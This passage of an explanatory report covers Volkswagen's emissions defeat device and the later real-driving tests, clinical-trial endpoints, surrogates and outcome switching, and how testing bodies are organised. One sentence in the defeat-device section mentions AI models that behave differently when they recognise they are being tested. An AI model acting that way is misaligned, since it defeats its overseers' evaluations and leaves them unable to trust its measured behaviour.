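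The team laid out five routes: a motorway near Los Angeles, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. The Los Angeles city route included part of the drive on which the official US test cycle was based. The team drove the Jetta and the BMW on four routes each and the Passat on all five. The legal limit was 43 mg/km.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory, mg/km | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
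|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 22 | 15 to 35 |
| Passat | 16 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | not tested | at or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The team also drove the Passat almost 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, though they stayed below it on flat stretches with cruise control on.

Thompson and colleagues had checked several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and all had covered fewer than 15,000 miles, so worn catalysts were unlikely. A cold engine emits more NOx, but the team began every road test with the engine warm, which should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory. When they ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, the two NOx results differed by about 19% on the US cycle and 5% on the European one, too little to explain road emissions of twenty times the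 limit.

The Jetta emitted between 19% and 90% more while its soot filter was burning itself clean, but that increase was also far too small to account for the result. The paper doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, and it warns against generalising from three cars. It showed that two cars that were clean in the laboratory were dirty on the road, while the BMW's better results suggested that the technology itself could work.

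### Volkswagen's admission

When California's regulator and the EPA investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. The regulators tested repaired cars, found that they still emitted too much, and refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained why. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars had a defeat device, a design feature that makes emission controls less effective outside the test than in it.

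EPA announced Volkswagen's violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. The defeat device software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). According to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*, these cars emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard.

According to the notice of violation, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In the standard test, a car on rollers follows a published schedule of speeds, and nobody needs to steer it. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and at other times it reduced them. The test was easy to recognise because it was the same every time. Recognisable tests are now also a problem with AI models that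 behave differently when they are being tested.

The case shows how weak the existing checks were, because every step that exposed the fraud came from outside the normal process. The ICCT chose the cars to make a different point, and the university's researchers happened to end up near a suitable laboratory. The researchers could measure the emissions but could not make Volkswagen explain them. The regulators could, because the company needed their approval to sell new diesels.

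### The truck engines of 1998

Regulators had dealt with a similar case in 1998, when six makers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government. Their engines met the NOx limit in the laboratory, but on the motorway the software switched to settings that saved fuel and produced more NOx. Under the settlements, the makers hired West Virginia University to evaluate measuring equipment and propose a mobile system for testing trucks on the road. The engine makers thus paid for some of the expertise the university had when it caught Volkswagen.

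EPA later had makers of heavy diesel engines test them in use and submit the data, which it published in *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*. It did not set up a comparable on-road programme for cars, so the diesels that Volkswagen sold with the illegal software from model year 2009 to 2015 were not covered, although the truck programme had started in time. EPA had already sued Volkswagen over defeat devices on four 1973 models, and Carder and colleagues report that the company settled for $120,000.

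Within a week of the 2015 announcement, EPA said it would start screening for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The West Virginia researchers also suggested "surprise" driving cycles and cycles that change periodically. Software written to detect one published schedule would miss these, though carmakers would object to having to meet a standard on a test they had never seen.

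### Real-driving tests and conformity factors

Europe was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke in September 2015, and the scandal made the subject harder to postpone. ICCT (2014) assembled portable-analyser data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 km. Almost all the organisations that provided the European data belonged to the Commission's working group on real-driving emissions. European officials and the industry therefore knew well before the scandal that laboratory results for diesels were unreliable.

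In the European real-driving emissions test, a technician fits a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) to the car and drives it on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly evenly between town, country and motorway. The rules limit temperature, altitude and how hard the driver can accelerate, but traffic determines the exact speeds, so software can't recognise the test simply by matching a known speed schedule.

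The results must stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. For diesel cars, which have a NOx limit of 80 mg/km, the factors have been as follows.

| New types from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road, mg/km |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.5, soon cut to 1.43 | 120, then 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The Commission said that the factor of 2.1 was temporary, to give carmakers time to redesign their cars, and that the factor of 1.5 allowed for error in portable analysers. Critics replied that the legislature had set a limit of 80 mg/km and that the Commission was letting cars emit twice as much. The European Parliament came within a few votes of blocking the factors in February 2016.

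Paris, Brussels and Madrid took the Commission to court, arguing that high factors would undermine their efforts to clean up city air. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to change a limit that legislators had set. The Court of Justice overturned this judgment in January 2022 because it decided that the cities had no right to bring the case. It did not rule on whether the Commission could raise the limit.

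The critics have fared better on the technical question. The allowance for measurement error fell from 50% to 10% within a few years, which suggests the original figure was more generous than the instruments required. Some allowance is reasonable, since a maker shouldn't fail because of a faulty reading. The transitional factor is easier to defend, because many diesels on sale at the time emitted several times the limit and a maker can't redesign an exhaust system in a few months.

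### Checks on cars already on the road

Before the scandal, the authority that had approved a European car was also the main body responsible for acting if the car turned out to be illegal. To act, it had to admit its own mistake, often at the expense of a large local employer. Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has required spot checks. Each member state must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of the tests must concern emissions. A country with 2.8 million new vehicles a year therefore has to do at least 70 tests, including at least 14 on emissions. The Commission can also run its own tests, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

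Fourteen tests are too few to cover every engine on sale, so the choice of cars matters a great deal. Remote sensing and complaints from outside researchers can help authorities decide which cars to test. Separate in-service conformity rules require approval authorities to check the emissions of cars up to five years old or driven up to 100,000 km, and allow accredited independent laboratories to run such tests too.

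Authorities now also have to check official carbon dioxide figures against cars in use. According to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*, they must report any deviation or "artificial strategies" to the Commission, which takes them into account when calculating a maker's average emissions.

In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software can be a defeat device even if it doesn't try to recognise a test. The ruling concerned a Volkswagen update for some European cars that reduced one of the NOx controls when the air was colder than 15°C or warmer than 33°C. A maker can justify such a device only in narrow circumstances, such as preventing sudden engine damage, and not if it operates for most of the year.

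### Newer diesels

Diesel cars approved under the real-driving rules emit much less NOx on the road than earlier ones. In ordinary driving, many stay below the 80 mg/km limit. Emissions still rise in freezing weather, under hard acceleration and on short city trips, when the catalyst may not get hot enough to work. Carmakers had reason to reduce emissions mainly in the conditions that the road test covers. Many of the road results also come from fairly new cars, so it is hard to tell from them how well the catalysts will work after ten years.

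The laboratory tests did work for some pollutants. All three cars in California emitted far less carbon monoxide than the limit allowed on every route, and their hydrocarbon emissions were also well below the limit, apart from slightly raised levels from the Jetta on two routes. The same tests failed for NOx, probably because of what it costs to keep the controls running. Diesel engines produce little carbon monoxide to begin with, and a catalyst removes much of that at no cost to the driver. Controlling NOx uses up fuel or urea, so a maker gains something by turning the controls down when nobody is measuring. The laboratory results looked equally good for all these gases, so it took independent measurements on the road to find the excess NOx.

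Soot filters have a similar gap, because they trap particles very effectively but have to burn them off every few hundred kilometres. The Passat's filter did this about every 756 km on the long drive. During a burn, the number of particles from the two Volkswagens rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold and exceeded the European limit, which did not apply in the United States. Between burns, both cars were below that limit. A two-hour road test can easily miss a burn.

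## How clinical trial endpoints are chosen, validated and protected from later change

Medical researchers cannot measure a drug's benefit as directly as an exhaust analyser measures a car's pollution, because they cannot tell whether a patient who recovers after taking the drug would have recovered anyway. They therefore compare groups of people, and most of their rules for running trials exist to keep that comparison fair.

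### What randomisation adds

Doctors once expected hormone therapy after the menopause to protect women from heart disease, because the hormones lower cholesterol and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. Women who took hormones also had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't, but they tended to be wealthier and healthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned American women to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo, and in 2002 it reported more heart disease among the women on hormones.

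Analysts of field data can adjust for factors in their records, as Kahane did for drivers' ages and the weights of their cars. Random assignment also balances unrecorded factors, on average. The groups can still differ by chance, so by convention researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

This protection applies only to the groups as they were randomly assigned. If many people in one group stop taking their drug and the researchers leave them out of the analysis, those who remain are no longer a random selection.

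### Defining the question

Suppose researchers in a hypothetical trial give a new painkiller to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. They count a person as a success if their pain has halved after twelve weeks. The drug makes many people sick, and 40 stop taking it, compared with 10 on the placebo.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the course | 60 people, 45 successes | 90 people, 36 successes |
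| Stopped because of side effects | 40 people, 12 successes | 10 people, 3 successes |

If the researchers compare everyone in the group they started in, the success rates are 57% and 39%, a benefit of 18 percentage points. If they count everyone who stopped as a failure, the rates are 45% and 36%, a benefit of 9 points. If they look only at people who finished, the rates are 75% and 40%, a benefit of 35 points. A company that could choose among these methods after seeing the results could pick the one that showed the largest benefit.

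FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) tells researchers to decide what treatment effect a trial will estimate before they design it. Regulators and drug companies from several regions wrote the guidance through the International Council for Harmonisation. Its central idea is the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect. To define one, researchers specify the treatments, the patient population, the variable they will measure in each patient, and the summary they will use to compare the groups, such as a difference in success rates. They must also specify when they will measure the variable, since a drug that relieves pain at two weeks may do nothing at twelve.

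They must then decide how to handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts, such as stopping the drug, taking a second drug or dying, that change what a measurement means or whether it exists. The guidance describes five strategies, each of which answers a different question.

| Strategy | Question about the painkiller |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do people fare after a doctor prescribes it, whether or not they keep taking it? |
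| Composite variable | How many people get relief and can also tolerate it? |
| Hypothetical | How would people have fared if, for example, no other painkiller had been available? |
| While on treatment | How much does pain fall for as long as people take it? |
| Principal stratum | How well does it work in the kind of person who can tolerate it? |

The 18-point benefit is the estimate for the treatment policy question, and the 9-point benefit is the estimate for the composite question. The 35-point benefit is not a reliable estimate for any of the questions. It compares people who could tolerate the drug with people who could tolerate a placebo, and these are different groups, so it only resembles an estimate for the principal stratum question. A proper one would require estimating which people on the placebo would have tolerated the drug, which nobody observed.

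FDA does not prescribe one strategy for every trial. The treatment policy strategy usually requires the fewest assumptions, but it cannot handle death when the variable is something like pain, because a dead patient has no pain score. In such cases, researchers often use a composite outcome, such as progression-free survival in cancer trials, which counts tumour growth or death, whichever comes first. The guidance casts doubt on estimating what would have happened if people who stopped because of side effects had carried on, since being unable to tolerate a drug is itself a bad result.

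Stopping the drug also differs from leaving the study. A person who stops the painkiller in week three can still report her pain in week twelve, and the estimand determines whether the researchers use her answer. If she leaves the study, her week-twelve answer is missing, and the researchers must make an assumption about it. They should then repeat the analysis under other plausible assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

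The framework is hard to apply. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) listed topics that still needed clarifying six years after the council finished the text. They belong to a working group sponsored by European drug-industry bodies, which have to apply the guidance.

### Effect size and sample size

Once the endpoint is fixed, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to be able to detect and calculate how many patients they need. For an endpoint that either happens or doesn't, such as death, the number in each group is roughly

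$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected proportions of patients with the event in the two groups. The constant 7.85 comes from two conventions. If the drug does nothing, the trial should have a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, and if the drug works as expected, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Suppose 10% of patients with a heart condition die within three years, and researchers hope a drug will reduce this to 8%. To detect this difference, they need about 3,200 patients in each group. If a fifth of the patients on the drug stop early and get no benefit, the difference shrinks to 1.6 percentage points and they need about 5,100 per group. Researchers who planned for a fall to 5% would recruit only 430 per group, and would probably miss a real fall to 8%.

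Now suppose the drug works by lowering blood pressure. If the average drop is 5 points, and patients' readings typically vary by about 15 points around their mean, a trial that measures blood pressure needs about 140 patients in each group and can finish within weeks. Surrogates are attractive because they allow smaller, faster trials. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) describes a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer that could have needed more than 50,000 men if it had counted deaths or symptoms. Its designers counted cancers found by biopsy instead and needed a third as many.

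### The heartbeat drugs

Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are almost four times as likely to die of heart complications. In the 1980s, the FDA approved drugs that suppressed these heartbeats in patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took the drugs, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

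The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths among heart attack survivors. Its researchers gave patients the drugs in a preliminary phase and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. The treatment had therefore already worked in every randomised patient, as judged by the surrogate endpoint of fewer extra beats.

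NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), over an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early, when 33 patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo had died suddenly. They later found that a third drug, moricizine, also increased the risk of death.

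Doctors were unlikely to notice this in their own patients. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have expected about two deaths in ten months instead of about one, and neither number would look odd among people with damaged hearts. Serious nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so patients showed no other warning signs. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people.

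### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already proposed a definition strict enough to exclude the heartbeat drugs. He called a measurement a surrogate only if a valid test of whether treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true endpoint. His main criterion for checking this is

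$$\lambda(t \mid S, x) = \lambda(t \mid S)$$

where λ is the rate of the true endpoint (say, death) at time t, S is the patient's surrogate readings up to then and x is the treatment. Once researchers know a patient's readings, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate also has to carry some information about the risk in the first place. In CAST, patients whose heartbeats the drugs had suppressed died more often than patients on placebo, so the treatment clearly mattered beyond its effect on the surrogate.

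A measurement can therefore be a good surrogate for one treatment and a bad one for another. In Prentice's example, a fall in smoking might be a fair surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

His criterion is hard to meet even where the link seems obvious. He considers evaluating breast cancer screening by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths from the disease. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis rarely die of breast cancer, but strict enough that, after the diagnosis, screened and unscreened women die at the same rate. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

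Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criterion is hard to verify and is equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are yes-or-no outcomes. It is hard to verify partly because researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and a small trial will often fail to detect a remaining effect even when one exists.

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and described four ways in which a correlated measurement can mislead. It may only accompany the disease, as yellow fingers accompany lung cancer, so that changing it does nothing. The disease may harm patients by several routes, and the drug may block only the one the surrogate reflects. The drug may help by a route the surrogate misses, so a trial could reject a good treatment. Interferon gamma probably worked this way in an inherited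 immune disorder, where it prevented serious infections but hardly changed laboratory measures of how well cells killed bacteria. Finally, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important risk.

They found examples across medicine. Quinidine doubled the share of patients whose heart rhythm was still normal after a year, from 25% to 50%, but raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%. Across 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9% and deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so overall mortality rose by 1%. But they also cite a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, in which cholesterol fell by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Someone who judged cholesterol as a surrogate from the early trials alone would have been too pessimistic about statins, the class of drugs that includes simvastatin.

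Statisticians now prefer to validate a surrogate with many trials at once. For each trial, they plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true endpoint and fit a line:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate in trial i, βᵢ is the effect on the true endpoint, and εᵢ is the part of βᵢ that the line doesn't explain. If the points lie close to the line, researchers can predict the benefit of a new drug from its effect on the surrogate. This trial-level correlation differs from a correlation among patients. Patients with fewer extra heartbeats lived longer than patients with many, but reducing the beats with encainide did not lengthen lives.

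The method needs many trials that measured the true endpoint, so it works best in fields where researchers have already done the slow work that a surrogate is meant to avoid. It gives limited reassurance about a drug with a new mechanism, because that drug's point may fall far from the line.

### Blood pressure and HIV

Blood pressure is one of the better surrogates. Total mortality fell by 17% in a large American programme that treated mild high blood pressure, starting with diuretics (drugs that make the body pass more water). A later trial in older people confirmed that low doses of diuretics prevented strokes and heart attacks.

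Even so, Fleming and DeMets worried about newer drugs, especially calcium channel blockers, which doctors prescribed widely because they lowered blood pressure. These drugs cost up to 30 times as much as diuretics, and no completed trial had shown that they prevented heart attacks in people with high blood pressure but no earlier heart disease. In a large trial reported in 2002, patients on one of them, amlodipine, had about as many heart attacks as patients on a diuretic, though more heart failure. The worst fears were therefore wrong. But doxazosin, which also lowers blood pressure, did worse in the same trial. Researchers stopped testing it early because about twice as many patients developed heart failure on it as on the diuretic.

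HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has an even better record. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets still doubted it as a surrogate, because the new protease inhibitors reduced the virus a lot but only briefly. Combinations of drugs then suppressed the virus for years, and deaths from HIV in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. Viral load probably works because nearly all the harm from HIV depends on the virus multiplying. This is close to Fleming and DeMets's ideal case, in which the disease has a single causal pathway and the surrogate lies on it.

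### The FDA's list of surrogates

US law distinguishes surrogates by the strength of the evidence. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, which is faster and provisional (statute quoted by RAPS, 2018, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation). In their joint glossary, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health call the first kind validated. They add a lower category, candidate surrogates, which researchers are still evaluating and which cannot support either kind of approval.

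A 2016 law requires FDA to publish the surrogates it has relied on, which it does in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The first version had 101 entries for adults and 56 for children. FDA notes that people had wrongly assumed it used only a few surrogates, such as viral load and blood pressure, in a small number of diseases.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the table for giving no justification for any surrogate, even though companies use it as a guide when they design trials. A surrogate can therefore gain acceptance simply because the agency accepted it before. Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, looked for the missing evidence by searching for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, on 37 surrogates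 for chronic diseases other than cancer. According to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says*, they found none for 22 of the 37. Some of those 22 may still be good surrogates, particularly in diseases with too few trials to pool.

### What became of accelerated approvals

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials to finish. It lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 2026). Most drugs approved this way are for cancer, and the usual surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and the time before tumours grow again.

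*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 22% had ended in withdrawal and 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had converted the other 63% to regular approval, but the summary reports that only 43% of all 46 had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Since the FDA converted 29 approvals and only 20 had shown a benefit, it converted at least nine that had not.

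The 43% figure is slightly harsh. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that seven trials had no results yet, and without them the share is 20 out of 39, or about half. Some of the remaining drugs may also lengthen lives without the trial showing it, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the survival difference under a treatment policy strategy. But patients and insurers were paying for these drugs in the meantime, and about half had no demonstrated benefit that patients would notice.

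The same study found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the study followed approvals only until 2023 and could not have observed a drug approved in 2017 taking 9.9 years to be withdrawn. The time from approval to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, which limited follow-up can't explain.

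Liu himself told RAPS that the programme succeeds in giving access to patients who have no good alternative. A patient with a year to live cannot wait for a survival trial, and some of the drugs work very well. Imatinib received accelerated approval in 2001 for a form of leukaemia, and many patients on it now live about as long as other people their age. The case for early access is strongest when the confirmatory trial follows quickly, but a company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor are also less willing to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

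In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more authority and a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs whose makers don't meet their commitments (HealthDay, 2024). The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies have to report progress every six months. The old procedure was slow. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, and the FDA did not withdraw it until April 2023.

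The reforms do not settle which endpoint the confirmatory trial must use. According to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals*, about a quarter of accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024 were for diseases other than cancer, and many of their confirmatory trials again used surrogates. A second trial with the same kind of surrogate can confirm that the drug changes the measurement, but not that patients live longer or feel better.

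### Registration and switched outcomes

Choosing a good endpoint in advance helps only if researchers then report it. Trials measure many things, and the extra measurements create extra chances of a lucky result. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 12 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is

$$1 - 0.975^{12} = 26\%$$

The figure is 0.975 because half of the 5% of false alarms point towards harm. Outcomes in real trials overlap, so the true chance is usually lower, but still well above the 2.5% for a single outcome.

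Researchers register a trial in a public database before it starts, to stop anyone from later presenting a lucky outcome as the planned one. They list the primary outcome, which will decide the trial's result, and the secondary outcomes, and the database records the date of every change. In 1997 Congress ordered the creation of the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements that a US government institute had funded. A significant benefit on the primary outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the early ones, had registered in advance. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some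 other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the early ones.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. Every trial's registration status depended on its date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could equally be responsible. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing trials. They could rule out a few explanations. For example, placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so the later trials weren't simply testing drugs against more effective treatments.

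The endpoints also changed. Sixteen of the early trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. Drugs change measurements like these more easily than they prevent deaths. But among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, seven of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones, so the change of endpoint explains little of the drop in trials finding a benefit. Registration remains a plausible cause of part of that drop.

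*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence. It compared what researchers registered with what they published for all 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change.

The published papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes in the trials' plans and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. Reporting broke the guidelines in some way for 58 of the 67 trials. That total includes minor lapses, and a better measure of serious misreporting is that 13 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome entirely.

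Goldacre and colleagues wrote a correction letter to the journal for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, although the *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes, with 27 of 28 correct. Its editors said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at another journal thought switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results, but readers can't check whether it did unless they know about the switch.

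The audit shows how often papers departed from their plans, but not how often the changes made a drug look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies for evidence on that question. In the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and in the eight studies that checked, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* also found an association between altered primary outcomes and significant results.

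Registration therefore makes switching detectable, but only if someone compares the published outcomes with the registered ones. Checking one trial took the COMPare team between one and seven hours, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a full public plan from before the trial. The FDA is in a stronger position than a journal's readers because it can see a company's plan and data before it decides on a drug.

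### From two trials to one

The FDA has recently tightened some of its expectations on endpoints and loosened others. In January 2025 it proposed criteria for when a confirmatory trial counts as under way. In August 2025 it issued draft guidance recommending that randomised cancer trials track overall survival for signs of harm, even if approval is based on another endpoint. This would make it easier to detect a drug that shrinks tumours but shortens lives.

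On 18 February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced a larger change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agency would by default require one adequate and well-controlled trial, with confirmatory evidence, instead of two. The new default covers common diseases as well as rare ones. BioPharma Dive reports that they called the old standard a "two-trial dogma" from the 1960s and argued that companies can now put their effort into one better trial.

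The law has changed little. *One and Done*, a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that Congress has allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. Many drugs have been approved this way, especially for cancer. One developer of cancer drugs told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The new default matters most in fields where companies still ran two trials.

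A drug that does nothing has a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. But requiring a second trial also blocks some good drugs. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, both will succeed only 64% of the time. A single large trial with a stricter threshold for significance could protect equally well against luck, but not against a mistake in how the trial was run or an unusual set of patients. NHTSA learned more from three laboratories crashing the Citation than it could have from one for the same reason. The strength of this protection therefore depends heavily on what the FDA accepts as confirmatory evidence.

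Critics have focused on how the FDA made the change. Former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that Makary and Prasad predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

Five days after that announcement, the FDA published draft guidance on treatments tailored to individual patients with rare diseases, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes as a "plausible mechanism" framework. When only a handful of people have a particular genetic fault, a trial with thousands of patients is impossible, so the case for a treatment has to rest more on how it works. The heartbeat drugs also had a plausible mechanism, but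 the argument is stronger for a disease caused by a single faulty gene, because correcting the fault acts on the one pathway that matters, much as suppressing HIV does. Such a treatment can still cause harm in other ways, such as by altering the wrong stretch of DNA, and with so few patients, even an increase in deaths as large as the one in CAST would be hard to detect.

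## How independent testing bodies are organised, and what experiments and failures show

Drug companies pay for and run most of the trials that the FDA uses to judge their drugs. The agency can still turn down a weak drug, because a company that wants to sell in the United States has no other regulator to go to. By contrast, a factory owner who dislikes a strict pollution auditor can often hire a more lenient one. A company's power to choose and replace its tester seems to matter at least as much as who pays for the testing.

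### Who does what

The table compares seven arrangements. The NHTSA row covers the agency's star ratings, not its checks on legal compliance. A notified body is an organisation designated by an EU member state to assess certain products, such as medical devices, under EU law. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies.

| Body | Writes the test | Chooses the sample | Runs the test | Pays | Publishes | After a failure |
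|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | NHTSA | NHTSA | Contract laboratories | Taxpayers | All ratings | Few stars, but the car stays on sale |
| IIHS | IIHS | IIHS | Its own laboratory | Car insurers | All ratings | A poor rating and no award |
| Euro NCAP | Euro NCAP | Euro NCAP, its members and some makers | Independent laboratories | Members and makers | All ratings | Few stars, but the car stays on sale |
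| UL | Committees that include makers | Maker, then UL's factory inspectors | Mostly UL | Maker | Certified products | No UL mark |
| TÜV and other notified bodies | EU legislators and standards bodies | Maker, then the body's auditors | The body, or the maker under its review | Maker | Little beyond the certificate | No certificate, so no legal sale |
| EU type-approval authorities | EU and UN rule-makers | Maker, with the authority's agreement | A laboratory the authority designates | Maker | The approval, with few test details | No approval, or a recall if the car is on sale |
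| FDA (new drugs) | Maker, with FDA advice | Maker's researchers, who recruit patients | Maker, through hospitals and contractors | Maker, plus a fee to the FDA | Reviews of approved drugs | Refusal, or a demand for more evidence |

Makers contribute money in five of the seven rows, but their influence varies a lot. According to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, each member organisation sponsors at least one test a year, and makers often ask for their own models to be rated. The procedure is the same whoever sponsors the test, and Euro NCAP can buy the car anonymously from a dealer or pick it at random from production. A maker could avoid a bad rating by not asking for one, but about 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating. GAO reports that NHTSA chooses models itself, without waiting for requests, and picks those that it expects to sell well or that have a new structure or better safety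 equipment.

Drug companies have paid the FDA a fee for each application since 1992. The law sets the fee, and a company owes it whether or not the agency approves the drug, so the FDA earns nothing extra from that application by being lenient. The industry still has some influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and beforehand the FDA negotiates with companies over how quickly it will review their drugs.

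### Accreditation and how a laboratory loses it

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. To be accredited under it, a laboratory must show that its staff are competent in particular tests, that its instruments are calibrated against recognised references, and that it knows how large the errors in its results are. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Such a comparison would expose a laboratory whose readings are always too high, as one laboratory's were in the Citation crashes.

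ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products. A laboratory reports how one kettle performed, while a certifier vouches for every kettle of that design, so the standard focuses more on how the certifier makes decisions. The person who grants the certificate must not have tested the product, and the certifier must not help to design it. The client may pay the certifier, as long as the certifier identifies and controls the risks to its impartiality.

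Accreditors visit laboratories and certifiers at least every two years, watch some of the work and read a sample of the files. If they find a fault, they set a deadline for fixing it. If the laboratory misses the deadline, they can suspend its accreditation for some or all tests, and then withdraw it. Evidence of fraud is enough to start a withdrawal. The laboratory can appeal. After a withdrawal, it may stay in business, but it can no longer issue accredited results. A notified body can also lose its designation, which stops it from issuing new certificates under EU law.

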